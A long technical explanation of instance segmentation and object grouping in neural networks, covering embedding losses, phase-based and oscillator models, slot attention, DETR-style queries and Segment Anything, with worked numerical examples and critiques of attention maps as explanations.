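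De Brabandere, Neven and Van Gool, in *Semantic Instance Segmentation with a Discriminative Loss Function*, give each pixel i a vector xᵢ of several numbers. Their loss also pulls and pushes, but each force stops at a set distance. If μ_A is the average vector of object A, the two terms are:

- **Pull:** the average of [‖xᵢ − μ_A‖ − δᵥ]₊² over the pixels of each object, then over the objects.
- **Push:** the average of [2δ_d − ‖μ_A − μ_B‖]₊² over all pairs of different objects A and B.

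The symbol [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero, so a pixel adds nothing to the loss when its vector is within δᵥ of its object's average, and a pair of objects adds nothing when their averages are at least 2δ_d apart. A third term, with a weight of 0.001, keeps the averages from drifting far from the origin.

When both terms are zero and δ_d is more than twice δᵥ, every pixel lies closer to all the pixels of its own object than to any pixel of another. To see why, take two pixels i and j of object A. Each is within δᵥ of μ_A, so the path from one to the other through μ_A is at most 2δᵥ long:

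‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ ‖xᵢ − μ_A‖ + ‖μ_A − xⱼ‖ ≤ 2δᵥ

Now take a pixel k of object B. The two averages are at least 2δ_d apart, and each pixel can shorten that gap by at most δᵥ:

‖xᵢ − x_k‖ ≥ ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ − ‖xᵢ − μ_A‖ − ‖x_k − μ_B‖ ≥ 2δ_d − 2δᵥ > 2δᵥ

With δᵥ = 0.5 and δ_d = 1.5, the vectors of pixels in the same object are at most 1 apart, and those of pixels in different objects are at least 2 apart. The program can therefore pick any pixel and collect every pixel whose vector is within 1.5 of it to get exactly one complete object. The weaker condition δ_d > δᵥ puts each pixel's vector nearest to its own object's average, which would be enough if the averages were known, but they aren't known for a new photograph.

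The guarantee holds only at zero loss. A trained network doesn't reach zero on new photographs, and a plain convolutional network can't reach it when an image contains exact copies of an object. When the loss is above zero, the program may cut one object in two if it starts from a stray vector.

The vectors place no condition on an object's shape. Two sticks that cross at their midpoints have the same centre, so centre offsets would merge them, and their bounding boxes may nearly coincide. The researchers show their network separating such sticks in synthetic images. They also acknowledge that a network trained on images with one object each would do badly on an image with many. The push term acts on pairs of objects, so it has no effect when each training image contains only one.

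### What the bandwidth decides

The researchers use a fast form of mean-shift clustering to avoid relying on a stray starting vector. Mean-shift starts at one vector, averages all the vectors within a certain distance, called the bandwidth, then moves to that average and repeats until it stops moving. Starting points that lead to the same place belong to the same group.

For the tags 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, a bandwidth of 0.05 gives three groups, because no tag has a neighbour in range. A bandwidth of 0.5 gives two. At 2.5, every starting point has all three tags in range and moves to their average, 1.7, giving one group. The number of people counted in the photograph therefore depends on the bandwidth, which is set outside the network.

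In *Recurrent Pixel Embedding for Instance Grouping*, Kong and Fowlkes (2017) derive the bandwidth from the training loss. Their vectors all have length 1, so they differ only in direction. The similarity of two vectors separated by an angle θ is s = ½(1 + cos θ), which is 1 for the same direction, ½ at a right angle and 0 for opposite directions. The loss penalises two pixels of the same object when s is below 1, and two pixels of different objects when s exceeds a limit α, usually 0.5. At that limit, the vectors of different objects should be at least 90 degrees apart. Each dimension has room for two objects, in opposite directions along its axis, so their 64 dimensions could hold 128 objects without penalty.

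Their version of mean-shift moves all the vectors at once, each towards a weighted average of the others. A vector at angle θ to the one being moved has the weight exp(δ cos θ). They set 1/δ = (1 − α)/3, which makes the gap between objects three standard deviations wide. With α = 0.5, δ is 6, so a vector in the same direction has a weight of e⁶, or about 403, and one at a right angle has a weight of 1.

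These weights favour small objects less than they appear to. Suppose one object covers 100 pixels and another covers 40,000, with their vectors at a right angle. In the first step, the two objects pull about equally hard on the small object's vectors, because each of the small object's own pixels counts 403 times as much and 100 × 403 is roughly 40,000. Kong and Fowlkes weight pixels in the loss so that every object counts equally during training, but the clustering formula has no such correction. The training limit of 90 degrees therefore does not guarantee that a small object stays separate from a very large one.

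The clustering steps are differentiable, so the network can learn from errors in the final vectors as well as the initial ones. Kong and Fowlkes mapped the resulting corrections and found them concentrated on ambiguous pixels near object boundaries. Small errors elsewhere received little correction because the clustering would repair them. The complete system achieved an average recall of 0.77, compared with the previous best of 0.56, in a test of how well ten candidate masks per image covered the true objects.

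### Why a plot can mislead

A plot can show one or two numbers per pixel in full, but with 64 numbers per pixel it loses almost all of the information. Kong and Fowlkes illustrate their results with random projections to three dimensions. Two unit vectors at a right angle are 1.41 apart, but a random projection from 64 dimensions to three keeps on average only 3/64 of the squared distance, so the typical distance in the plot is about 0.31, and some pairs are much closer. Two objects that are completely separate in the full space can therefore overlap in the plot.

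This kind of plot can't show a gap that doesn't exist, because dropping dimensions never moves two points farther apart. Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE can exaggerate gaps as well as hide them. To find out whether two objects are separable, it is best to measure the distances in all 64 dimensions.

Even a complete plot shows only which pixels the network groups together, not why. If the pixels of two parked cars form two tight clusters, the network may have separated them by colour, by position or by what stands next to each car, and the plot would look the same in all three cases. An offset arrow at least shows where in the image the network places the object's centre.

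### Putting position back

Novotny and colleagues showed that adding coordinates rescues a network that can't tell identical dots apart. Their semi-convolutional operator does this by simple addition. If Φ(u) is the two-number output of a convolutional network at pixel u, the new code is

Ψ(u) = Φ(u) + u

Suppose training makes Ψ equal to the same point c for every pixel of an object. Then Φ(u) = c − u, which is an arrow from the pixel to c. The learned code is then a kind of Hough vote, and Novotny and colleagues draw it as arrows over the photograph. Unlike in ordinary Hough voting, the training doesn't specify where c should be. It can be any point that suits the object and has no stated meaning, so an arrow that misses the centre isn't necessarily an error.

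The training loss only pulls each pixel's code towards the average code of its object. For an ordinary embedding this would be useless, since the network could reach zero loss by giving every pixel the same code. Novotny and colleagues report that this loss is enough here but don't explain why. A likely reason is that Φ would have to change steadily with position to bring all the codes in an image to one point, which a convolutional network can't easily do. Identical cars still get different codes, as they do with centre offsets.

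People in a photograph usually wear different clothes, and the network should be able to use that difference. Novotny and colleagues therefore let Φ include extra numbers without adding coordinates to them. The affinity between two pixels, a score for how strongly they are linked, can then be split into two factors, one for the distance between the points they indicate and one for their difference in appearance. Both factors must be high for a strong link. The appearance factor is as hard to interpret as any other learned vector, though the first factor can still be drawn as arrows.

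A single bandwidth also fits large and small objects poorly, because a lorry's pixels will land farther from their common point than a distant pedestrian's. *Instance Segmentation by Jointly Optimizing Spatial Embeddings and Clustering Bandwidth* (2019) adjusts the bandwidth to each object during training. Its loss depends on the overlap (IoU) of the final mask, so pixels only need to land within a region around the object's centre, whose size varies by object.

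Zhang and Wonka (2019), in *Point Cloud Instance Segmentation using Probabilistic Embeddings*, give every point its own uncertainty. They work with 3D scans of objects, where the task might be to tell the four legs of a chair apart. For each scanned point i, the network predicts a position μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, which together define a Gaussian cloud. The similarity of two points is the overlap of their clouds. In the simplest version, where a cloud has the same spread in every direction, it is

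κ = [(σᵢ/σⱼ + σⱼ/σᵢ)/2]^(−3/2) · exp(−‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² / 4(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

The second factor falls as the positions move apart, and the first falls as the spreads become unequal. Two points can therefore have the same position and still belong to different parts. If their spreads are 1 and 4, their similarity is 2.125^(−3/2) ≈ 0.32, and the program would separate them because it requires at least 0.35 to group two points. This method could tell apart a plate and a table with the same centre, which centre offsets can't do.

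This makes the word "uncertainty" a little misleading. The network can set the spread to keep two parts apart, whether or not its estimates of their positions are uncertain, so the spread is partly another learned code. The system improved on the previous best average precision by 3.1 per cent on PartNet, a collection of 3D objects divided into parts. It also used a new loss for finding the centres, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the spread alone.

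### Size for what, angle for which object

Phase codes give each unit an activation strength, which represents whether a feature is present, and an angle, which represents the object it belongs to. This solves the problem of the red apple and the green pear, because "red" and "apple" can share one angle and "green" and "pear" another. The idea comes from the temporal correlation hypothesis, a disputed theory in neuroscience. It holds that neurons signal that a feature is present by how often they fire, and which object it belongs to by which other neurons they fire in time with.

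*Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) uses phase to group pixels in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Every value passing through this Complex AutoEncoder is a complex number m·e^(iφ), with a magnitude m and an angle, or phase, φ. The input pixels all have phase 0. Training compares only the magnitudes of the output with the original image, so it needs no object labels.

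A gating mechanism makes each unit's output depend on the phases of its inputs. Each layer computes its weighted sum twice, once with the complex numbers and once with only their magnitudes, and averages the magnitudes of the two results. Suppose a unit has three inputs of magnitude 1, each with a weight of ⅓. The average is 1 if their phases match, but ½ if the phases are evenly spaced around the circle, because the complex numbers then sum to 0.

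- If all three inputs have the same phase, both sums are 1 and so is the result.
- If the third points the opposite way, the complex sum has magnitude (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = ⅓ and the other sum is still 1. The average is ⅔, exactly what the unit would produce without the third input.
- If the third is at a right angle, the result is 0.87, so about 62 per cent of its contribution gets through.

Features with opposite phases therefore hardly affect each other, so the network can process two objects separately. On images of two simple shapes, the full model had a perfect foreground ARI of 1.00. The score fell to 0.07 without the gate and to 0.10 without the learned phase shifts.

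Reading out the objects takes another clustering step. The program plots the phases as points on a circle and moves those with small magnitudes towards the centre, because they are close to random. It then runs k-means, which divides the points into a given number of clusters. That number is set to the true number of objects plus one for the background, so this step requires the number of objects in advance.

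The model also worked on images with two triangles of the same orientation, scoring 0.95. Since the triangles look the same, it presumably distinguishes them by their positions and surroundings in the small 32×32-pixel image.

### How many directions fit

The Complex AutoEncoder's score dropped to 0.67 on images with four shapes. To test whether the number of objects or their variety caused the drop, Löwe and colleagues created images that each contained two of five possible shapes, and the score rose to 0.97. The number of objects is therefore the main limit. A model trained on images with two shapes scored only 0.76 on images with three.

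Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2023), in *Rotating Features for Object Discovery*, replaced each complex number with a vector of n numbers so that the model could represent more objects. The vector's length still represents the presence of a feature, and its direction represents the object. The gate works as before. With six or more dimensions, the model separated the same four shapes that the earlier model could not.

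| Model | Objects per image | Foreground ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Complex AutoEncoder | 3 | 1.00 |
| Complex AutoEncoder | 4 | 0.67 |
| Rotating Features, 8 dimensions | 4 | 0.99 |
| Rotating Features, 10 dimensions | 10 | 0.96 |

The ten-object images were deliberately easy, with a unique colour and a unique depth value for each shape.

Four objects on a circle can be at most 90 degrees from their neighbours. This limit can't fully explain the failure, because ten objects in ten dimensions are only about 96 degrees apart even in the best arrangement. On a circle, uncertainty between two objects can also look like a confident assignment to another one. Löwe and colleagues found that where two shapes overlap, the phase tends to lie between those of the two shapes, which they interpreted as a sign of uncertainty. If four objects have phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a pixel halfway between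 the first and the third has exactly the phase of the second or the fourth. With more dimensions, a direction halfway between two objects need not match that of a third.

Löwe and colleagues argue that Rotating Features should handle more than ten objects. They placed points on high-dimensional spheres by computer and found that, with enough dimensions, adding points beyond the first ten hardly reduced their separation. This shows that many well-separated directions are available, but a trained network may not use them. In the compressed middle layer of their own network, they could extract at most two objects. On images of a digit and one shape, matching each class to the pixels with the most similar direction gave masks with an overlap of 0.79. When they added a second shape, the overlap fell to 0.23, slightly below the 0.27 from assigning labels to the masks at random.

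### Colour as a hidden cue

To read groups from Rotating Features, the program first scales every output vector to length 1. A colour image has one vector per colour channel at each pixel, so the program averages their directions, leaving out channels whose vector had an original length below 0.1. Otherwise, a red object and a blue object would separate simply because they are active in different channels.

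The network still used colour as a cue. When Löwe and colleagues coloured the four shapes at random and increased the number of possible colours, the network began to group different shapes of the same colour together. Adding a depth value for each object solved the problem. A map of the directions would have shown that two shapes were in one group, but not why. The researchers could identify colour as the cue because they controlled the images and changed one property at a time.

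The directions do show where a grouping is doubtful. Löwe and colleagues plotted each pixel's distance from its nearest cluster centre and found larger distances where objects overlapped, along boundaries and in areas that the model had grouped wrongly. They also showed that pixels can be grouped without knowing the true number of objects. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with each pixel as its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups up to a set distance. With a model trained on images of six objects, this gave fairly stable scores on images with two to ten, while k-means with a fixed number of clusters became much worse as objects were added. The set distance has to come from the training images, so it plays the same role as the bandwidth in mean-shift.

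On photographs, most of the success of Rotating Features came from DINO, a separate vision transformer trained without labels. Löwe and colleagues tested the method on the Pascal collection by comparing each annotated object with the predicted mask that overlapped it most and averaging the IoU. Rotating Features scored 0.28 on raw pixels and 0.41 on DINO's output. Dividing every image into rectangles scored 0.25, and plain k-means on DINO's output scored 0.36.

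### Oscillators that fall into step

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, let the directions settle through repeated interaction. Their system, AKOrN, builds on the Kuramoto model from physics, in which each oscillator i has a phase θᵢ that changes at the rate

ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The first term is the oscillator's own speed. The second moves the oscillator towards the phase of oscillator j if Jᵢⱼ is positive and away from that phase if Jᵢⱼ is negative. Suppose two oscillators have no speed of their own and phases of 0 and 60 degrees. With J = 1 and a step of 0.1, each moves about 5 degrees towards the other, so the gap shrinks to about 50 degrees. With J = −1, the gap grows to about 70 degrees.

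AKOrN replaces the phase with a vector xᵢ of length 1 and updates it as follows:

1. Add up the influences on oscillator i: yᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ. The vector cᵢ comes from the image and stays fixed, so it keeps pulling the oscillator in one direction.
2. Remove the part of yᵢ that points along xᵢ, since it could only change the length, and add the oscillator's own rotation: Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + yᵢ − (yᵢ·xᵢ)xᵢ.
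3. Take a small step, xᵢ + γΔxᵢ, and scale the result back to length 1.

In the version that groups best, an attention mechanism recomputes the connections Jᵢⱼ at each step from the current state of the oscillators. After a set number of steps, a readout forms weighted sums of the oscillators and keeps only the lengths of those sums. These lengths don't change if every oscillator turns by the same angle, so the readout depends on the oscillators' relative directions.

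The final groups come from agglomerative clustering of the features this readout computes. The clustering doesn't use the oscillators' directions themselves, so an animation of the oscillators synchronizing shows only part of the mechanism, and crowding on the sphere doesn't directly set the number of groups.

Miyato and colleagues trained AKOrN without object labels and tested it on CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with textured objects. Its foreground ARI was 88.5 out of 100, compared with 92.9 for the best slot-based model, in which a small set of vectors compete to explain parts of the image. On scenes where objects and background share similar textures, AKOrN scored 77.0 and the slot-based model 86.2. AKOrN scored slightly higher, 87.7 against 86.5, on shapes and materials absent from training.

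To test the oscillators more fairly, Miyato and colleagues also trained networks that repeat ordinary attention or convolution layers. AKOrN did better than these networks on all five synthetic datasets. The repeated-attention network's clusters often mixed objects with background and followed background texture and highlights on the floor. The oscillator layer therefore contributes more than repetition alone. On real photographs, AKOrN did best on Pascal. On COCO, which is larger and more varied, it was competitive with two slot-based models but fell behind SPOT.

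Some later work applies the architecture to tasks that don't involve images. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) uses a modified AKOrN for reasoning tasks, after the original was difficult to train on a set of hard Sudoku puzzles.

AKOrN also drops half of the original phase code, because its oscillators can't represent a feature's absence. In Rotating Features, a short vector means that a feature is absent, but every AKOrN oscillator has length 1. Miyato and colleagues expect AKOrN to do poorly on memory tasks for this reason, and they suggest relaxing the fixed length in future versions.

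## Grouping by slots, object queries and prompts

Networks that use tags, embeddings or phases need a separate clustering program to produce the final grouping. Other networks group pixels directly, using a small set of vectors. Each vector comes to represent one region of the image and has its own mask.

### Slots that compete for each location

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) calls these vectors slots. Its module takes the features that a convolutional network computes at each location, with position codes added, and divides them among K slots.

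1. Draw K starting slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the network has learned.
2. Score every location against every slot. The score is the dot product of a learned projection of each, divided by √D, where D is the length of the projected vectors.
3. At each location, apply a softmax over the slots, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. For each slot, average the features of all locations, weighting each location by the slot's share of it.
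5. Update the slot with a small recurrent network that combines its old value with this average.
6. Repeat from step 2, for three rounds in training.

Suppose a location on the left car's door scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B. Slot A's share is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for slot B. If slot B's score rises to 2, each slot's share becomes 0.5, even though slot A's score hasn't changed. The slots compete in the sense that one slot's share of a location can grow only if the combined share of the others shrinks.

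The averages then make the slots more different from each other. Suppose three locations have features 10, 6 and 2, and slot A has shares of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 in them, with the rest going to slot B. Slot A's average is (8.8 + 3 + 0.24) / 1.5 ≈ 8.0, and slot B's is about 4.0. In the next round, slot A will usually fit the first location even better, and slot B the third. Locatello and colleagues show that a slot can still cover parts of several objects after the first round, but that the slots settle on individual objects by the second.

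The random start matters because two slots with the same starting values would get the same shares and updates in every round. Position codes similarly help separate identical cars, whose matching pixels could otherwise be divided among the slots in the same way.

Training needs no object labels. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, a second softmax makes the masks add up to 1 at each pixel, and the model is trained to make the combined picture match the original. On CLEVR6, computer-generated scenes with up to six simple solids, the masks had a foreground ARI of 98.8 out of 100, and on a greyscale version of the scenes they had 98.5. The score was 91.3 on flat coloured shapes but only 69.4 on white shapes against black, so colour evidently helps a good deal with flat shapes.

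### Too many slots, or too few

The user sets the number of slots. Locatello and colleagues trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, and the surplus slots contained only background. The background was usually spread over all the slots instead of filling one, an error that foreground ARI doesn't measure. All slots start from the same distribution, so their number can change after training. With 11 slots, the same model still separated objects well in scenes of up to ten. If there are fewer slots than objects, at least one slot has to cover parts of more than one object, or some object is left out.

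The training loss does not penalize splitting an object. If one slot reconstructs the front of a car and another the rear, the resulting image can be as accurate as if one slot had reconstructed the whole car. In one of five training runs on images of Tetris-like blocks, the model divided the images into stripes. Its reconstruction error was much higher than in the other runs, so the researchers could detect the failure without labels, and they excluded that run from the reported score of 99.5. A model that split objects but still reconstructed them well would be harder to detect without labels.

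### Learned queries and one-to-one matching

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that uses 100 object queries in place of slots. The queries are learned vectors, and they are the same for every image (*Conditional DETR V2*, 2022). A transformer encoder first lets all image locations exchange information. In each decoder layer, the queries then exchange information with each other (self-attention) and collect information from the image (cross-attention). Finally, each query yields either a class and a box or the label "no object".

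In cross-attention, the softmax runs over locations instead of queries. If a query scores 2 at one of four locations and 0 at the other three, the location with the score of 2 gets a weight of 7.39 / 10.39 ≈ 0.71. A second query with the same scores also gives that location a weight of 0.71. Cross-attention therefore doesn't prevent two queries from detecting the same car, and DETR relies on training to prevent such duplicates.

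During training, a procedure called Hungarian matching pairs each true object with one query so that the total cost is as low as possible. The cost of a pair is low if the query gives the correct class a high probability and its box fits well. The costs for two cars and three queries might be:

| | Left car | Right car |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Query 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Query 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

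Query 1 fits the left car best, but pairing them leaves query 2 with the right car, for a total mismatch of 1.7. The opposite pairing has a lower total, 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so training uses that pairing and moves query 1's prediction towards the right car, query 2's towards the left car and query 3's towards "no object". Renumbering the cars doesn't change the result, so it doesn't matter that their labels are arbitrary. Each car can have only one query, so a second prediction of the same car counts as an error.

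A new photograph comes with no labelled objects to match with predictions, so the trained network has to avoid duplicates by itself. Carion and colleagues tested this by reading out predictions after every decoder layer and applying non-maximum suppression, which deletes overlapping ones. This improved average precision after the first layer, which means that the layer had produced duplicates. The benefit shrank with depth, and after the last layers the suppression slightly lowered average precision by removing correct boxes. The researchers explain that a single layer can't compare the outputs of different queries, but self-attention in later layers can suppress duplicates. Average precision rose by 8.2 points between the first layer and the last.

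### From a query to a mask

DETR finds boxes first and needs an extra part to produce masks. *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) describes Mask2Former, which produces masks directly. One branch of the network computes an embedding for every pixel. To produce a query's mask, the network takes the dot product of the query's vector with each pixel's embedding and converts it to the probability that the pixel belongs to the mask.

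For example, a query vector (2, −1) and a pixel embedding (1.5, 0.5) have a dot product of 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. A pixel with the embedding (0.5, 2) has a dot product of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so it stays outside the mask. This resembles grouping by pixel embeddings, but the query replaces the cluster centre and there is no bandwidth to choose. The limitation Novotny and colleagues described remains, because two pixels with the same embedding have the same dot product with every query.

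Mask2Former also restricts what each query can read. If X is the matrix of query vectors and l is the layer, the update is

X_l = softmax(M_{l−1} + Q_l K_lᵀ) V_l + X_{l−1}

Q contains projections of the queries, and K and V contain projections of the image features. M is 0 where the previous layer's mask was above 0.5 and −∞ elsewhere. Since e^(−∞) = 0, locations outside that mask get zero attention weight. The mask can still grow, because each layer recomputes it from all the pixels.

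On COCO, with the same basic image network, Mask2Former reached a panoptic quality of 51.9 after 50 passes through the training images. Its predecessor MaskFormer reached 46.5 after 300 passes, and DETR reached 43.4 after more than 500. Mask2Former also used a stronger pixel branch and features at several resolutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masked attention.

### What queries come to stand for

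Carion and colleagues plotted the centres of all the boxes that 20 of DETR's queries predicted on the COCO validation images. Each query tended to predict boxes of certain sizes in certain areas, usually in several combinations, and almost all sometimes predicted a box as large as the image. A query therefore works partly like a position detector, although it was not assigned a position.

DETR's queries don't seem to specialise strongly by class. No training image contained more than 13 giraffes, but DETR found all 24 in an image the researchers composed as a test. If only a few queries could report giraffes, it would have missed some. However, this is a single image, and the result doesn't rule out weaker preferences.

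*MDETR* (2021) points out that the number of queries effectively limits how many objects the model can detect at once. COCO images contain seven objects on average, so most of the 100 queries should end in "no object". When Carion and colleagues replaced every "no object" answer with the query's next most likely class, at that class's low confidence, average precision rose by 2 points, so some of the discarded boxes must have been on real objects.

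Mask2Former produces candidate masks even before the first decoder layer, by taking dot products between its learned queries and the pixel embeddings. Cheng and colleagues compare these queries to a region proposal network, the part of older detectors that marks where objects might be.

*DAB-DETR* (2022) makes each query's preference for position explicit by splitting the query into a content vector and an anchor box with a position and size. Each layer moves the box closer to the object. Drawing the box after each layer shows where it went wrong, but the content vector still has to be decoded.

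### What an attention map leaves out

Researchers often display a query's attention weights as a heat map over the photograph. In DETR's decoder, Carion and colleagues found that these weights fall mostly on an object's extremities, such as heads and legs. In the encoder, the attention map for a point on one animal instead covered that animal and left out its neighbours.

Carion and colleagues suggest that the encoder separates the instances, so the decoder needs only the extremities to determine the class and the edges of the box. If so, a decoder map of two overlapping elephants shows where the query collected information about size, but the elephants were already separated in the encoder. Removing the encoder layers lowered average precision by 3.9 points overall and 6.0 points on large objects, which is consistent with this account. But average precision doesn't distinguish merged objects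 from other errors, and the model still reached 36.7 without an encoder, so the encoder can't be the only source of separation.

The attention map also leaves out two parts of the update formula. The first is the value from V that each attention weight multiplies. A weight of 0.8 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.08, whereas a weight of 0.2 on a value of 3 contributes 0.6, so the map would highlight the first location even though the second has more influence. The other part is the query's previous vector X_{l−1}, which contains everything from earlier layers. In Mask2Former, agreement between the attention map and the previous layer's mask isn't evidence either, because the mask determines where attention may fall.

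Slot Attention's maps are closer to a grouping because the softmax divides each location among the slots. However, the high scores on CLEVR6 were measured on the decoder's masks, not on the attention maps. Locatello and colleagues measured the attention maps in a different model, trained to list the properties of up to ten objects, and obtained an ARI of 78.0. They consider such maps useful for finding errors, but write that more work is needed before the weights can count as explanations of a prediction. An attention map shows where a query or slot drew information from, but not why it used that region.

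### A click that fits several objects

*Segment Anything* adds a user's prompt to this design. Its model, SAM, encodes the image once. It also encodes the position of a user's click, and a small decoder combines this code and a learned output token with the image features. The decoder then converts the output token into a linear classifier and applies it at every location, again by taking dot products between one vector and many. The click's position lets SAM tell two identical cars apart.

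A user who clicks on a shirt may want the shirt or the person wearing it. If the training masks show each of them half the time, training pushes a single output towards an intermediate value at every pixel on the person but outside the shirt. SAM avoids this by producing three masks and correcting only the one with the lowest loss for each example, which lets the outputs specialise in different answers. If the three losses are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, training moves only the second output closer to the annotator's mask. SAM also estimates the IoU of each mask and ranks the three by that estimate.

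Sometimes none of the three masks is the one the user wants. *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants only the skin of a face, while SAM's mask of the face includes the hair. A small shift in a prompt, such as a click, can also change the mask greatly. Jiang, Li and Cheng's survey *Prompt Engineering in the Segment Anything Model* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties. SAM handles each click separately, so two clicks on the same car can produce inconsistent masks.

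To list all the objects in a photograph, SAM runs on a grid of 32 by 32 clicks, which gives up to 3,072 candidate masks. The program keeps those with a high estimated IoU that barely change when the probability threshold moves slightly up or down, then deletes duplicates, leaving about 100 masks per image. The list therefore depends on the grid and the cut-offs as well as on the network. SAM can miss a small object between grid points, though running it again on enlarged parts of the image reduces that risk.

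In *SparseSAM*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed SAM's image features to see which details the decoder needs. In the encoder, they clustered the 4,096 patch vectors and replaced each with the average of its cluster. With 128 different vectors left, SAM kept 93 per cent of its original overlap score on one test collection, and with 256 it kept nearly all of it. They conclude that the decoder depends more on contrast between regions than on the exact vector of each patch. The score is an average over whole images, so it doesn't show whether two touching cars of the same colour would still fall into different clusters.

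### From clicks to phrases

SAM 2 added a memory for video, and *SAM 3* (2025) then added prompts that specify a concept with a short phrase or an example image. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this as a change from a spatial problem to a semantic one, because the model has to search the image for whatever matches the concept.

The change also affects grouping. A click on one of two cars indicates which one the user means, but the word "car" applies to both, so the model has to separate them without that help. *SAM 3* divides the work between recognition, localisation and tracking, and still accepts the older kind of prompt. It reports twice the performance of earlier systems on its own benchmark for concept prompts, in both images and video. It has difficulty with terms from outside its training domains. When it returns nothing for an unfamiliar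 term, it may have failed to recognise the concept, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it can separate the objects.

### Whether slots are still needed

Networks trained on annotated masks now separate objects much better than slot models do. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that the field's original goal, a separate representation for each object, has largely been achieved. They propose segmenting the image first and then encoding each object from its own pixels.

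The first experiment compares three slot models with SAM and with HQES, a segmentation network trained on about 151,000 images. The test scenes are computer-generated and contain 3 to 10 objects in Movi-C and 11 to 23 in Movi-E. Best overlap is the average IoU between each true object and its best-fitting mask.

| Model | Movi-C: foreground ARI | Movi-C: best overlap | Movi-E: foreground ARI | Movi-E: best overlap |
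|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| Dinosaur | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-Dinosaur | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The gap is much wider in best overlap, which, unlike foreground ARI, penalises masks that spill into the background.

The second experiment tests whether the masks are useful. Image classifiers often rely on the background, for instance by treating water as a sign of a water bird. Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each object, placed it on grey and classified it with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. They used two methods to choose which cut-out would provide the answer. One is based on how certain five classifiers are, and the other selects the cut-out for which the true label gets the highest probability.

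| Test (accuracy in per cent) | Whole image | HQES, chosen by certainty | HQES, chosen by true label | FT-Dinosaur, chosen by true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 | 92.1 |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 | 57.7 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 98.4 |

The paper's headline results use the true label to select a cut-out, and that label isn't available in practice. This method also gives the classifier several chances, since any cut-out that produces the correct answer can be selected. Rubinstein and colleagues use it to measure mask quality and don't propose it as a working system. Choosing the right object without the label remains unsolved. The gain on Waterbirds shrinks from 12.4 points to 3.2, and on ImageNet-9 the cut-outs do worse than the whole image.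 HQES still beats the slot model when both use the same selection method, so its masks do have an advantage.

They also used the masks to examine CounterAnimals, a dataset of photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. CLIP is 15.0 points more accurate on the photographs with usual surroundings. When they replaced the background with grey, the gap was still 8.5 points. More than half of the gap must therefore come from something other than the background, probably because the animals themselves are harder to recognize in the unusual photographs.

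These experiments make a strong case against using slots when the only goal is good masks. They don't show that a network can learn to group without being told what an object is, as slot models attempt to do, because HQES learned from masks that follow annotators' decisions about where objects begin and end. Rubinstein and colleagues answer that the ban on supervision is artificial, since infants also have motion and depth to learn from. That is a good argument for training on video and depth, but it does less to justify annotated masks, because infants don't receive outlines of objects. The dispute is over whether a few vectors have to learn to represent regions without labels, not whether they can represent them, since SAM also obtains its masks from learned tokens.

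*Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) cites Rubinstein and colleagues and takes a similarly practical approach. It states that no model has yet learned both the grouping and the object representations from scratch on natural images, and that the models that group well rely on encoders trained on millions of images. It therefore uses given masks during training and studies only the representations. The paper treats the original problem of slot learning as unsolved, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues think solving it is largely unnecessary.

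### Clusters offered as the explanation

In *CLUENet*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to make an image classifier's grouping explain its decision. Their network repeatedly sorts image locations into clusters, and they call it transparent because anyone can display the clusters. Each round of clustering has three main steps.

1. Divide the feature map into a grid, usually of 7 by 7 cells, and average each cell to get 49 starting centres.
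2. Update each centre with a weighted average of all locations, giving more weight to similar ones, and mix in some of the original cell average.
3. Assign each location to the single most similar centre, and add a transformed copy of that centre, scaled by the similarity, to the location's own features.

These assignments are part of the calculation that produces the network's answer, unlike a heat map, which is computed afterwards. The network classified 82.4 per cent of Mini-ImageNet images correctly, against 79.3 per cent for the best earlier clustering network in the comparison.

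The displayed clusters still leave out much of the calculation. Step 2 builds each centre from all locations, so a patch of branch can influence the "bird" centre even if the map assigns that patch to another cluster. The map also doesn't show how close each assignment was, so a location with similarities of 0.70 and 0.69 to two centres gets the same solid colour as one with 0.70 and 0.10. Because step 3 adds the centre to the location's existing features, information can also reach the classifier without passing through any cluster.

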